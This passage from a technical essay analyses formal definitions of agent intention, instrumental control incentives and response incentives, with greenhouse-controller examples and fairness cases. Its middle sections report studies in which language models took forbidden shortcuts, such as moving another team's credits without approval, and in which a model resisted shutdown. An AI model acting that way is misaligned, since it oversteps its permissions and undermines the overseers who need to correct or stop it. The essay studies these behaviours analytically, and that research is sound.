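Only the last guarantee matches pumping, so $\{X, T\}$ is a smallest set. By Ward and colleagues' definition, the controller therefore intentionally gives the plants one unit of water in total, even though they would get one unit under either command. This contradicts the paper's corollary that an agent cannot intentionally cause an outcome that is the same under every policy.

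The proof compares the total under the two commands with nothing else changed, but the guarantee on the total matters only once the groundwater is guaranteed too. The theorem can still be proved, because the paper's definition of an actual cause also allows us to freeze other variables at their actual values. If we freeze the groundwater at 1 and withdraw the pump command, the mains open and the total rises to 2. The command is therefore an actual cause of the total being 1, even though the total doesn't depend on it. The same repair works for other smallest sets if we freeze whatever else is guaranteed in that circumstance. An agent can only intend outcomes that its decision causes, but when there is a backup, a decision can cause an outcome without changing it.

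### Fixing the outcome and watching the behavior

These calculations require the agent's beliefs and utility function, which we can't read directly from most trained systems, so Ward and colleagues also propose a behavioral test. We observe what the agent does, fix an outcome at the value its behavior would have produced, and observe the agent again. If it changes its policy, and no smaller change to the environment would have had this effect, the agent intended the outcome.

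Ward and colleagues apply this to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs through a level to collect a coin, normally at the far right. An agent trained only on such levels kept running to the right-hand end even when the experimenters put a coin directly in front of it. Guaranteeing the coin didn't change its behavior, so the coin had not been a sufficient reason for running to the end. A second agent, trained on levels with coins in various places, stopped heading for the end when the coin was right in front of it, so it had intended to get the coin. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that checking every possible smallest set is infeasible in practice.

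Ward and colleagues also tried the test on the language model GPT-4. A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call the emergency services and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. The ambulance plays the same role as the mains in case C, since it arrives whatever GPT-4 replies. Ward and colleagues take the change in GPT-4's answer as evidence that it had intended to get the user medical help.

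In another set of dialogues, GPT-4 had instructions to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a yellow fruit until the user mentioned a banana, then agreed that a banana would be a good breakfast. If the user mentioned an apple instead, it kept hinting. When the instructions added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 first tried to elicit "monkey" and moved on once it succeeded, as we would expect if "monkey" was a means to its goal.

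One of these illustrative dialogues shows how the test can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognized what the text was about until the user mentioned it, or the mention may have made it weigh avoiding harm more heavily against being helpful. The added sentence was supposed to change only the outcome, but it may have changed the model's beliefs or its goals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) makes the general point that we can interpret an animal's behavior because we are fairly sure what it wants, but we are often unsure of both the goals and the beliefs of language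 models.

### Varying the alternative route in newer models

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) changed the environment more systematically. They gave ten language models seven computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, the model has to keep a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall. The official procedure is to scale down services and request an extension, and the shortcut is to take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Each task had eight versions, and each model attempted every version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs.

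In the basic version, the rules forbade the shortcut and the official route worked. The models took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs. When the experimenters blocked the official route, this rose to 37 of 210. Two other versions permitted the shortcut. The models took it in about 8 percent of runs when it helped with the task and in less than 1 percent when it didn't. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference.

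So the models mostly took the shortcut when they needed it, as the reasons view would predict. In 74 of the 83 cases where the researchers' review of the records confirmed that the shortcut was aimed at the task, the model had tried the official route first. Shortcut use also varied widely across models. Two Gemini models took 57 of the 86 shortcuts in the whole experiment, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none. When the official route to the budget task was blocked, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished, but GLM-5.1 transferred 500 credits.

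The model has to carry out the official route itself, so that route is more like the second job in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example than the backups in the greenhouse cases. To guarantee the outcome, a version would have to ensure that the task is completed whatever the model does, and none of the eight does. A version in which the finance department was certain to cover the shortfall would be closer to a guarantee. If the model still moved the credits in that version, it would need some reason other than securing the outcome.

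Such a version would help separate motives that can lead to the same behavior. A model that resists shutdown may be trying to stay on, or it may only be trying to finish its task. In 2025, Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined a setting in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had resisted shutdown. The model's reasoning pointed to a misguided attempt to finish what it took to be the main task, and the resistance disappeared when the prompt made clear that complying with shutdown took priority. This is good evidence against a drive to survive, but the researchers changed the instructions and did not guarantee that the task would be finished. To apply the intention test, they would have to guarantee that it would be finished after the shutdown and see whether the model still resisted.

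A change in behavior can also have more mundane causes. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that an agent handled instrumental goals well, as it did rearrangements that left a task equally difficult, but irrelevant cues resembling goals affected its behavior. A sentence saying that the outcome is guaranteed could be such a cue. The UK AI Security Institute notes that a model might delete important material because of conflicting instructions or a misunderstanding. *Model Incrimination* provides six environments in which researchers can practice distinguishing bad intent from confusion.

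Even an unambiguous result wouldn't show where a goal came from. GPT-4 pursued "banana" because the prompt told it to. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that an objective the experimenter supplies is enough to explain the behavior, so the experiment can't establish that the model has one of its own. This matters for questions about agency and blame, but less for the greenhouse, where the engineer wrote the utility function and wants to know only which means the controller will use.

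### When the test has nothing to detect

The behavioral test has another problem, which would remain even if we could fix outcomes perfectly. In case A with $r = 0.99$ and free pumping, the controller pumps because of the outage days. If we guarantee the groundwater, pumping and not pumping both yield 1, so the controller has no reason to stop. If it carries on, we will see no change and wrongly conclude that it never pumped for the groundwater.

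A small penalty for pumping solves the problem in this case. If the penalty is 0.005, pumping yields 0.995 and not pumping yields 0.99, so the controller pumps. If the groundwater is guaranteed, not pumping yields 1, so the controller stops pumping.

Ward and colleagues resolve the tie by assumption. They prove that the behavioral test agrees with their definition of intention if the agent acts optimally under every intervention and departs from the reference policy only when doing so is strictly better. Such a controller would leave the pump off whenever pumping gained it nothing. But maximizing expected utility doesn't guarantee this behavior, because a controller that breaks ties in favor of pumping gets the same utility.

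*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) gives Ward and colleagues' definition of intention in two forms. Under the formal version, an outcome is intended if guaranteeing it would make another policy equally preferable. Under the practical version, it is intended if the agent would have chosen differently had the outcome been guaranteed. An agent that finds two policies equally preferable may choose either, so when pumping is free, the outcome can be intended under the formal version but not the practical one.

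With perfect mains, the controller does equally well whether or not it pumps, even before we guarantee the groundwater. If it keeps pumping after the guarantee, that doesn't show it had a hidden reason to pump, nor does stopping show that the groundwater was its reason, because it could have stopped at any time without loss. Putting a price on pumping no longer helps, since at any positive price the controller wouldn't have pumped even without the guarantee.

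*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) includes a safeguard against this. Its method looks back at what an agent did and generates counterfactual scenarios to collect more evidence of intention. It also measures the agent's agency over the outcome, and returns no verdict if the average across the scenarios is too low. With perfect mains, the controller in cases A, B and C has no power over whether the plants get water, so a test based on behavior should return no verdict. The definition of intention does give a verdict, that the controller has no reason to prefer pumping, but this doesn't tell us whether it will pump.

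## Where the views part: several policies are equally good

With perfect mains and free pumping, the controller in cases A, B and C gets a utility of 1 whatever it does, so every policy is optimal. A behavioral test of intention therefore has nothing to detect. The instrumental control incentive has a different problem, because its definition requires utility to depend on the groundwater under every optimal policy, which here means under every policy.

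More generally, a controller that observes nothing and pumps with probability $p$ has an expected utility of

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] = (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[U_0] + p\,\mathbb{E}[U_1] = \mathbb{E}[U_0] + p \times TE.$$

All policies are therefore equally good exactly when the total effect is zero. If the mains fail one day in 1,000, we have one policy to check, but if they never fail, we have infinitely many.

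If the controller observes something first, the total effect has to be zero given each observation, not just on average. Suppose pumping gained 1 on dry mornings and lost 1 on equally common wet ones. The average would be zero, but a controller with a soil probe would do best by pumping only on dry mornings.

### The jump at perfect reliability

In case A, a controller that pumps scores one point less if it loses the groundwater, however reliable the mains are. But at $r = 1$ it is also optimal to leave the well alone. Giving groundwater to a controller that does this adds nothing to its score, because the plants already have mains water. The incentive is absent if groundwater makes no difference under at least one optimal policy.

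| Reliability $r$ | Total effect of pumping | Optimal policies | Loss if the groundwater disappears | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | always pump | 1 | present |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | always pump | 1 | present |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | always pump | 1 | present |
| 1 | 0 | all | 1 if it always pumps, 0 if it never does | absent |

As $r$ rises to 1, the total effect shrinks smoothly, while the incentive stays at full size until it vanishes at $r = 1$. The incentive also vanishes at $r = 1$ in cases B and C, but there the loss is only $1 - r$, which is already close to zero when $r$ is near 1.

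A single policy, never pumping, causes the jump in case A. With perfect mains, a controller that never pumps loses nothing if the groundwater disappears. Any other controller loses a point on each day it pumps, so one that pumps with probability $p$ loses $p$ on average. This loss is 0.5 for a controller that tosses a coin and 0.001 for one that pumps one day in a thousand.

The incentive can be absent even if the mains sometimes fail, because it depends on how reliable they are given what the controller observes. Suppose that in case A the mains work nine days in ten, pumping is free, and an alarm reports any outage before the controller decides. During an outage, only pumping is optimal and the groundwater is worth 1. On the other days, the controller knows that the mains work, so the two commands are equally good and the incentive is absent. Without the alarm, the controller had the incentive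 every day, so installing the alarm removes it on 90 percent of days, even if the controller keeps pumping exactly as before.

### Does the alternative decision come before or after the policy?

In the additive variant of case A, $U = X + B$, and utility is 1 under every policy when the mains are perfect. Setting the groundwater to $X_0 = 0$ leaves only the mains water, so average utility is $1 - p$, a change of $-p$. Setting it to $X_1 = 1$ makes the average $2 - p$, a change of $1 - p$.

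| Probability of pumping $p$ | Difference with $d = 0$ | Difference with $d = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 |

Every row contains a difference of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other, but each column contains a zero, because removing groundwater makes no difference to a controller that never pumps and adding it makes none to a controller that always pumps. A random alternative wouldn't help, because if groundwater came up with probability $q$, independently of the controller's own coin, the average difference would be $q - p$, which is zero when $p = q$.

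Whether the incentive is present now depends on the order of two phrases. Write $\forall$ for "for every", $\exists$ for "there is", and $\pi^*$ for an optimal policy. If we choose $d$ after the policy, the condition is

$$\forall \pi^*\ \exists d:\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U],$$

and the additive greenhouse meets it. If we choose $d$ before the policy, the condition is

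$$\exists d\ \forall \pi^*:\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U],$$

and the additive greenhouse fails it.

The published versions differ on this point. Here $z$ is the observation, and $\mathbf{W}$ is the set of variables that replaces $X$ in the latest version.

| Version | Condition | Where $d$ comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Carey and colleagues, 2020 | $\forall \pi^*\ \exists z, d:\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid z] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid z]$ | after the policy |
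| Everitt and colleagues, 2021 | given $z$, $\forall \pi^*:\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid z] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid z]$ | unstated |
| Carey, 2024 | given $z$, $\forall \pi^*:\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{\mathbf{W}_d} \mid z] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid z]$ | unstated |

The later versions don't quantify $d$, but they must mean "for some $d$". They can't mean "for every $d$", which is how mathematicians often read an unquantified variable, because $d$ has to differ from the command that the controller gives anyway. The question is where to put the quantifier.

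The theorem about diagrams doesn't settle this, because the model in its completeness proof has only one optimal policy. Everitt and colleagues explain the incentive by picturing two copies of the decision, which is more helpful. For an agent with a given policy, the copy that acts only through $X$ matters if at least one setting of it changes utility. This lets $d$ depend on the policy, as in the 2020 definition, which seems the better one. In the additive greenhouse, a controller that always pumps would do worse without the groundwater, and one that never pumps would do better with more. It would be odd to conclude that the groundwater doesn't matter to them just because it takes opposite changes to affect their utility.

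The problem also doesn't depend on adding up units of water. In ordinary case A with $r = 0.995$ and a pumping cost of 0.005, both commands average 0.995. Losing the groundwater reduces the result by 1 for a controller that always pumps, and gaining it adds 0.005 for one that never pumps. Again, neither value of $d$ makes a difference to both controllers, so the incentive is present if we choose $d$ after the policy and absent if we choose it before.

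The 2020 version also chooses the observation $z$ after the policy, whereas the later ones fix it first. With a single decision, the order makes no difference. Suppose that for each alarm signal there is some optimal policy under which the groundwater doesn't matter given that signal. What a policy does when the alarm is silent has no effect on its results when the alarm sounds, so we can combine one policy's response to silence with another's response to the alarm. The combined policy is also optimal, and under it the groundwater never matters. So if every optimal policy has some signal given which the groundwater matters, then there is at least one signal for which this is true under all optimal policies.

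### Three ways to break the tie

The simplest way to break the tie is to add a small penalty for pumping. If the penalty is 0.001 and the mains are perfect, never pumping is the only optimal policy, and in case A the incentive is absent. But a bonus of 0.001 for pumping makes always pumping the only optimal policy, and then the incentive is present with a difference of 1. If running the pump really costs money, the model should include that. But if the modeller adds a penalty or bonus only to break the tie, the choice between them determines whether the incentive is present.

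Trying both a small penalty and a small bonus for pumping is more informative. In cases B and C with perfect mains, the incentive is absent either way, since the plants get water from the mains if the groundwater disappears. In the additive variant, it is present either way. With the penalty, the controller leaves the pump off, and extra groundwater would raise its utility by 1. With the bonus, it pumps, and losing the groundwater would lower its utility by 1. This is another reason to choose $d$ after the policy. If we choose it before, the incentive disappears at the exact tie and returns when we add either a penalty or a bonus.

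The jump in case A also remains when there is a cost, but it moves to the reliability at which the controller stops pumping, which is 0.995 if the cost is 0.005.

Another repair is to treat perfect mains as the limit of very good mains. As $r$ approaches 1 in case A, the difference stays at 1, so we would count the incentive as present at $r = 1$. This gives the right answer for every greenhouse with free pumping and slightly imperfect mains. However, we have to take the limit of the size of the difference, not the limit of the verdicts. In cases B and C the incentive is present at every $r$ below 1, so the limit of the verdicts would be "present" even though the difference shrinks to 0.

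The limit also depends on how we approach it. Suppose the cost of pumping shrinks as the mains improve. If the cost is always half of $1 - r$, the controller pumps and the difference stays at 1. If the cost is always twice $1 - r$, the controller never pumps and the difference, $1 - r$, shrinks to zero. Both sequences approach the same greenhouse, with perfect mains and free pumping. The controller is indifferent there, but taking the limit with pumping free throughout doesn't show this.

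We could also report the size of the difference for each optimal policy instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. In case A with perfect mains, a controller that pumps with probability $p$ would lose $p$ without its groundwater. In cases B and C, the difference is zero for every optimal policy. This is the most accurate report, and it shows that the jump at $r = 1$ comes from a sudden change in which policies are optimal. In case A, a controller that always pumps would lose 1 without its groundwater at every value of $r$, and one that never pumps would gain $1 - r$ from having some, so neither figure jumps at $r = 1$.

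The drawback is that we need the functions as well as the diagram. The numbers also depend on the units of utility, since doubling every utility doubles every difference without changing any decision. In their later essay, Everitt and colleagues leave quantifying an agent's degree of influence to future work. We also can't tell from a list of sizes which of the tied policies the controller will follow.

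### A combination lock

When an agent makes several decisions, its incentives at one of them can depend on what it does at the others. Carey therefore fixes the rules for the other decisions, which leaves a model with one decision, and checks whether the incentive is present there. The incentive is "A-optimal" if it is present for all optimal policies and "E-optimal" if it is present for at least one. The corresponding "pre-optimal" versions consider every policy, including bad ones.

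Carey's example is a lock with the combination 9, 9. An agent enters two digits, the lock stores them, and utility is 1 if it opens and 0 otherwise. If the agent enters 9 first, it needs the second stored digit to be 9, so it has an instrumental control incentive on that digit. If it enters 8 first, the lock stays shut whatever the second digit is, so the agent has no such incentive. Because the only optimal policy starts with 9, the incentive is A-optimal, but it is not A-pre-optimal.

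Carey proves that an A-pre-optimal incentive is also A-optimal, an A-optimal one is also E-optimal, and an E-optimal one is also E-pre-optimal. Ruling out the E-pre-optimal version therefore rules out the other three. We can rule it out from the diagram by treating the other decisions as ordinary variables and applying the test for a single decision.

The original lock has only one optimal policy, so A-optimal and E-optimal incentives are the same there, but they can differ when there is a backup. Suppose the lock opens with 9 followed by 9, and also with 0 followed by any digit. The second digit matters if the agent starts with 9 but not if it starts with 0, so the incentive is E-optimal but not A-optimal.

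These labels apply only to the rules for the other decisions. For the decision we are examining, Carey's definition still requires a difference under all optimal policies, so the labels don't resolve the tie in the greenhouse, where there is only one decision. We could try to avoid the distinction by treating both digits as one decision with a hundred options, but Everitt and colleagues point out that we can then no longer say which decision an incentive belongs to. We would also still have to choose between "all" and "some", because with the modified lock, 9, 9 ties with the ten combinations that start with 0, and the second digit matters only under 9, 9.

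### What optimality forces and what it permits

We can apply Carey's practice to the greenhouse by stating whether an incentive holds under all optimal policies or under some of them. The "some" version is present on $X$ if there is an optimal policy and a decision $d$ for which the two averages differ. When pumping is free, the versions give these results:

| Greenhouse | All optimal policies, $d$ chosen before | All optimal policies, $d$ chosen after | Some optimal policy |
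|---|---|---|---|
| A, $r = 0.99$ | present | present | present |
| A, $r = 1$ | absent | absent | present |
| A, additive, $r = 1$ | absent | present | present |
| B and C, $r = 1$ | absent | absent | absent |

The "some" version removes the jump in case A and still distinguishes case A from cases B and C. The diagram test also works for this version, because the soundness proof covers every policy and the "some" and "all" versions agree in the model used to prove completeness.

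The argument for "all" is that an incentive should be something that optimality forces on the agent. Everitt and colleagues use the same standard for fairness. In their example, a university predicts applicants' grades and can see their gender, which carries no information about grades. A predictor could treat applicants differently because of their gender, but at least one optimal predictor ignores it, so the unfairness is possible but not incentivized. As Carey and colleagues state the theorem behind this, a designer can have an optimal policy that is fair in this sense exactly when there is no incentive to respond to the attribute. A designer who gets the verdict "absent" therefore knows that fairness is possible without losing accuracy. In case A with perfect mains, the same verdict means that the greenhouse can do without groundwater at no loss.

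The controller may still rely on a variable when the incentive is absent under the "all" version. That version is also sensitive to options that the controller never takes. In case A with $r = 0.9$, pumping is the only optimal policy. If we add a second command that waters the plants equally well from a rain tank, the incentive disappears because an equally good policy doesn't use the well. But the controller may keep pumping every day with the mains shut, and it would still lose a full point without groundwater.

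What optimality permits matters more to someone who wants assurance. *On the Complexity of Sequential Incentive Design* (2020) takes this approach to a problem in which a principal pays an agent to reach a target state. In one of its examples, the agent has two optimal policies, one that reaches the target with certainty and one that never does. The paper assumes that the agent will follow an optimal policy that breaks the principal's requirement if there is one, and otherwise the optimal policy that costs the principal most. Under these assumptions, a tie between a policy that meets the requirement and one that breaks it is as bad as a failure, so the paper accepts payments that come within an arbitrarily small amount of the optimum.

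The "some" definition is weak because it predicts very little. Under it, when the mains are perfect, the controller in case A has an incentive on groundwater even though it has never pumped and would lose nothing by never pumping. Calling this an "incentive" is misleading, and "possible dependence" would be closer.

An engineer who wants to protect the well needs both versions. In case A with perfect mains, the incentive is absent under "all", so she learns that a controller could leave the well alone without any loss to the plants. It is present under "some", so she also learns that nothing yet makes the controller do so. If she adds a penalty of 0.001 for each day of pumping, never pumping becomes the only optimal policy, and the incentive is absent under both versions.

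## Response incentives when two channels carry the same signal

A controller's inputs, like its outputs, can back each other up. Two thermometers may register the same frost, or an order may reach the greenhouse by radio on some days and by cable on others. Designers need to know what a decision depends on to ensure that a machine reacts when someone presses its shutdown button, or that a program ranking applicants doesn't react to race.

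### Useful observations and influential variables

An observation is material if the agent would do worse without it. Let $V^*(M)$ be the highest expected utility attainable in a model $M$, and let $M_{X \not\to D}$ be the same model without the arrow from $X$ to the decision. Then $X$ is material if

$$V^*(M_{X \not\to D}) < V^*(M).$$

Materiality applies only to variables that the agent sees. The response incentive also covers variables further back. In the definition that Everitt and colleagues use, a policy responds to $X$ if there is some value $x$ and some setting $\varepsilon$ of the random inputs for which

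$$D_x(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon).$$

$X$ has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it.

$D_x(\varepsilon)$ is the decision the agent makes after we set $X$ to $x$ and let the consequences reach the agent by every route. The definition therefore uses the total effect of $X$ on the decision. The total effect of pumping was an average over days, but here we compare decisions in each circumstance separately, and the agent responds to $X$ if its decision differs in even one. If changing $X$ switched a heater on in half of all circumstances and off in the other half, the average effect would be zero, but the controller would still respond to $X$.

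Carey and colleagues introduced the response incentive because an older concept, the observation incentive, applied to every variable that the agent would benefit from seeing. For example, a pilot has an incentive to observe the plane's altitude even if the altitude sensors are broken. A response incentive requires both a reason to react to the variable and a working channel that carries information about it to the agent.

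A variable can also have a response incentive without being worth observing. In the university example, an applicant's race affects which high school they attend, and the school affects their later grades. The program that predicts grades takes the school as an input. Adding race as an input would not improve its predictions, because in this model race affects grades only through the school. But changing an applicant's race could change their school, and therefore the prediction. If the university hides the school from the program, race becomes useful information, but the program has no way to respond to it.

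### Removing useless observations

To find possible response incentives from a diagram, we first delete the arrows into the decision from observations that cannot help. An observation cannot help if, once we know the decision and the other observations, no path in the graph can carry information between it and any utility the decision affects. Information can pass along a chain of causes, or between two effects of a common cause, unless we know the variable in the middle. If two arrows point into the same variable, information can pass through it between their sources only if we know that variable or something it affects.

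Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram admits a response incentive on $X$ if and only if a directed path still leads from $X$ to the decision after this deletion. In the university example, the deletion removes the only path from gender to the prediction, but the path from race through the school remains.

Deleting the arrows from useless observations is safe because any optimal policy stays optimal when it receives fixed possible values in place of the real ones. The real values carried no useful information, so expected utility stays the same. The resulting policy can respond only to variables that reach it through the remaining arrows.

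For the other direction, we need a model in which every optimal policy responds to $X$. In the simplest case, a coin $K$ comes up $1$ or $-1$, the agent sees $W = X \times K$, and utility is $K \times D$, where the decision $D$ can be $-1$, $0$ or $1$. Normally $X = 1$, so the agent sees the coin, copies it and gets a utility of 1. If we set $X$ to 0, the agent always sees 0, so its decision is independent of the coin and $K \times D$ averages 0 under any policy. The average was 1 before, so the decision must have changed in some circumstance.

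### Two thermometers, one frost

Now suppose a greenhouse controller switches a heater on ($D = 1$) or off ($D = 0$). Frost, $F$, occurs on half of all nights, and utility is 1 if the heater is on exactly when there is frost. The controller sees two perfect thermometers, $T_1 = F$ and $T_2 = F$. It should heat when both report frost and leave the heater off when neither does. Since they never disagree, its rule for disagreements has no effect on its utility. This leaves four optimal policies that involve no random choice:

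| Policy | $T_1 = 1,\ T_2 = 0$ | $T_1 = 0,\ T_2 = 1$ | Thermometers it responds to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow $T_1$ | on | off | $T_1$ |
| Follow $T_2$ | off | on | $T_2$ |
| Heat if either reports frost | on | on | both |
| Heat only if both report frost | off | off | both |

All four policies respond to the frost, because changing $F$ changes both readings. But one policy ignores $T_1$ and another ignores $T_2$, so neither thermometer has a response incentive on its own. Neither thermometer is material, because the controller still gets 1 if it loses only that one.

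Carey extends both concepts to sets of variables. If we remove both thermometers, the controller has to guess, and its utility falls from 1 to 0.5, so the pair is material. The pair also has a response incentive, because if we set both readings to 0 on a frosty night, every optimal policy leaves the heater off. Similarly, in case D, neither the well nor the rain tank had an instrumental control incentive alone, but the two together did.

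The diagram admits a response incentive on each thermometer because it doesn't show that their readings are identical. Suppose instead that each is wrong one night in ten, independently of the other, and that frost occurs on half of all nights. When the two disagree, the chance of frost is 50 percent, so adding the second thermometer still leaves the controller right on 90 percent of nights.

If frost occurs on only three nights in ten, it is less likely than not when the thermometers disagree. The best rule is to heat only if both report frost, which is right on 93.6 percent of nights, compared with 90 percent for a single thermometer. Every optimal policy now responds to both thermometers. Whether one of them is redundant can therefore depend on how common frost is, even when the thermometers stay the same.

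### One order, two channels

In the next greenhouse, the controller has to obey an order $C$ from the gardener, which is 1 for "open the vents" and 0 for "keep them shut". A switch $S$ determines whether the order travels by radio ($S = 1$) or by cable ($S = 0$), and the unused channel reads 0:

$$W_1 = C \times S, \qquad W_2 = C \times (1 - S).$$

The controller sees the two channels but not the switch. Its utility is 1 if $D = C$ and 0 otherwise.

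| Order $C$ | Switch $S$ | Radio $W_1$ | Cable $W_2$ | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 or 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every optimal policy responds to the radio. If the gardener uses the radio to order the vents open and we force $W_1$ to 0, the controller receives two zeros and keeps the vents shut. The same argument applies to the cable. Each channel is also material, because if $C$ and $S$ are independent coin tosses, a controller that loses one channel is right only three times in four.

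Yet no optimal policy responds to the switch. If we change $S$ while the order is 1, the signal moves from one channel to the other, and the vents open as before. If the order is 0, both channels stay at 0. The switch affects two variables that the controller depends on, but its total effect on the decision is always zero.

A path-specific effect, which passes a change only along chosen arrows, gives a different result. When $C = 1$ and the switch $S$ changes from 1 to 0 along $S \to W_1 \to D$ alone, the radio goes silent, but the cable keeps its reference value of 0, so the controller keeps the vents shut. The effect along this path is −1.

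When $C = 1$, the equations are $W_1 = S$ and $W_2 = 1 - S$. A controller that opens the vents if either channel reads 1 follows the rule $D = \max(W_1, W_2)$. These are the equations of the choice-triggered backup (case A) with perfect mains, except that the switch replaces the pump command, the channels replace the two water supplies, and the decision replaces utility.

This case differs from case A in one way, which appears when the switch starts at 0. Changing it to 1 along the radio path alone makes both channels read 1, which never happens in normal operation. In case A, the utility function determines what two supplies are worth. Here the outcome depends on the controller's policy, and optimality doesn't determine how a policy treats a combination that never occurs. A controller that opens the vents if *at least one* channel reads 1 will open them, but a controller that opens them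 if *exactly one* does will keep them shut. Both policies are optimal, so the path-specific effect from this starting point can be 0 or −1.

The two channels together also have a response incentive, although the switch, which acts only through them, has none. The definition of a response incentive lets us set the channels to any values, including zero for both. The definition of an instrumental control incentive allows only values that another decision would have produced, which is why the pair of supplies in the additive variant of case A had no instrumental control incentive.

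These results are good for the gardener. Everitt and colleagues point out that a response incentive can be desirable, for example on a shutdown button. Here the controller responds to the order and is indifferent to how it arrives.

### Counterfactual fairness

In debates about fairness, a response incentive is usually bad news. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to an individual if it would have had the same probability had a sensitive attribute $A$, such as race, been different. For a person with attribute $a$ and observed information $z$, the requirement is

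$$\Pr(D_{a'} = d \mid z, a) = \Pr(D = d \mid z, a)$$

for every decision $d$ and every alternative attribute $a'$. Like the response incentive, this condition lets the change in $A$ reach the decision by every route.

Some optimal policy is fair in this sense exactly when $A$ has no response incentive. In the easy half of the proof, the lack of a response incentive means that some optimal policy never changes its decision when $A$ changes, so that policy is fair.

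Counterfactual fairness concerns the probability of a decision, while a response incentive concerns the decision in each individual case. Suppose a university finds admitting and rejecting an applicant equally good, so it tosses a coin. Heads means "admit" for men and "reject" for women, and tails means the reverse. Everyone has a 50 percent chance of admission, so the policy is counterfactually fair. But on any given toss, changing the applicant's gender would change the result, so the policy does respond to gender.

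Everitt and colleagues solve this by removing the coin. They put the possible decisions in a fixed order and always choose the first one that the fair policy has any chance of making. Because the policy is fair, the attribute doesn't affect which decisions have a chance of being made, so the new policy doesn't respond to it. The new policy is also optimal, because an optimal policy only randomizes between equally good decisions. So if at least one optimal policy is fair, there is no response incentive. Kusner and colleagues considered a stricter definition of fairness that would forbid the university's coin, but preferred the one based on probabilities.

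Equal group averages are not enough to meet either condition. *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (Ashurst, Carey et al., 2022) describes a program that predicts who will pass the final test of a music course. Men and women do equally well in the final test, but an initial test is biased: all highly talented men pass it, compared with 90 percent of highly talented women. If the program is given only the initial result, its average prediction is 0.04 lower for women than for men. If it is also given gender, it can correct for the bias and the gap disappears.

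In the corrected program, the total effect of gender on the prediction is zero on average, but gender still has a response incentive. Among those who pass the initial test, the program gives women a 0.903 chance of passing the final one and men 0.907, so someone who would have passed the initial test as either a man or a woman gets a different prediction depending on gender.

### Cancellation that removes a bias

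A sensitive attribute can also act through two routes that cancel for each individual, as the switch does. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, an insurer wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also tend to prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else.

To put numbers on this, let $A$ be 1 for members of that group and let $G$ be 1 for aggressive drivers, with each determined by an independent coin toss. Let the preference for red cars be $X = A + G$, and let the number of accidents be $G$. An insurer that sees both $X$ and $A$ can predict accidents perfectly with the rule

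$$\hat{Y} = X - A = G.$$

Race affects this prediction by two routes. Belonging to the group raises $X$ by 1, which raises the prediction by 1, but the term $-A$ lowers the prediction by 1. The total effect is zero for every driver, so the rule is counterfactually fair. Kusner and colleagues prove that the same cancellation occurs in any linear model with this structure. The rule would still fail a path-specific test that forbids any direct effect of race, because the direct effect is −1.

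Hiding race from the insurer removes the direct effect, as *Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint* (2020) notes for predictions in general. The insurer's best remaining rule is $\hat{Y} = X/2$. A calm driver outside the group still gets a prediction of 0, but an equally calm driver inside it gets 0.5. The insurer now overcharges calm drivers in the group because of their race, even though it no longer uses race as an input. I think the total-effect test gives the right answer here, unlike a ban on the direct effect.

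### Which routes are unfair?

The answer is less obvious when people disagree about one of the routes. In the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley, faced claims of bias because its graduate programs rejected women more often than men. Women had applied more often to departments with high rejection rates. Chiappa and Gillam (2018) consider the effect of gender through choice of department fair. In *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, they object that Kusner and colleagues' definition treats the whole effect of gender as a problem. They would require only that the decision stay the same when gender changes along the unfair routes.

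Suppose, to simplify, that being a woman leads an applicant to choose a department that marks 2 points harder, and that the university adds 2 points to every woman's score. Gender then has no total effect on the score, so the policy satisfies counterfactual fairness. If gender's effect through the choice of department is considered fair and its direct effect unfair, the policy fails the path-specific test, because the direct effect is $+2$. Without the bonus, the policy would pass the path-specific test but violate counterfactual fairness.

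Kusner and colleagues partly agree with the objection. In their supplement, they find the higher rejection rate acceptable if the applicant controls the choice of department, and they offer a path-dependent version of their definition for such cases. The disagreement is then about whether the choice was free, which cannot be determined from a causal diagram.

Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, let people who know the field decide which routes are fair. For a construction job, a strength test may be a fair route from gender to hiring, but it wouldn't be for an accounting job. The number of children an applicant has would be an unfair route in either case. They also cite an American court's standard for employment discrimination, under which the question is what the employer would have done if the employee's race had been different and "everything else had been the same".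 This corresponds to the direct effect.

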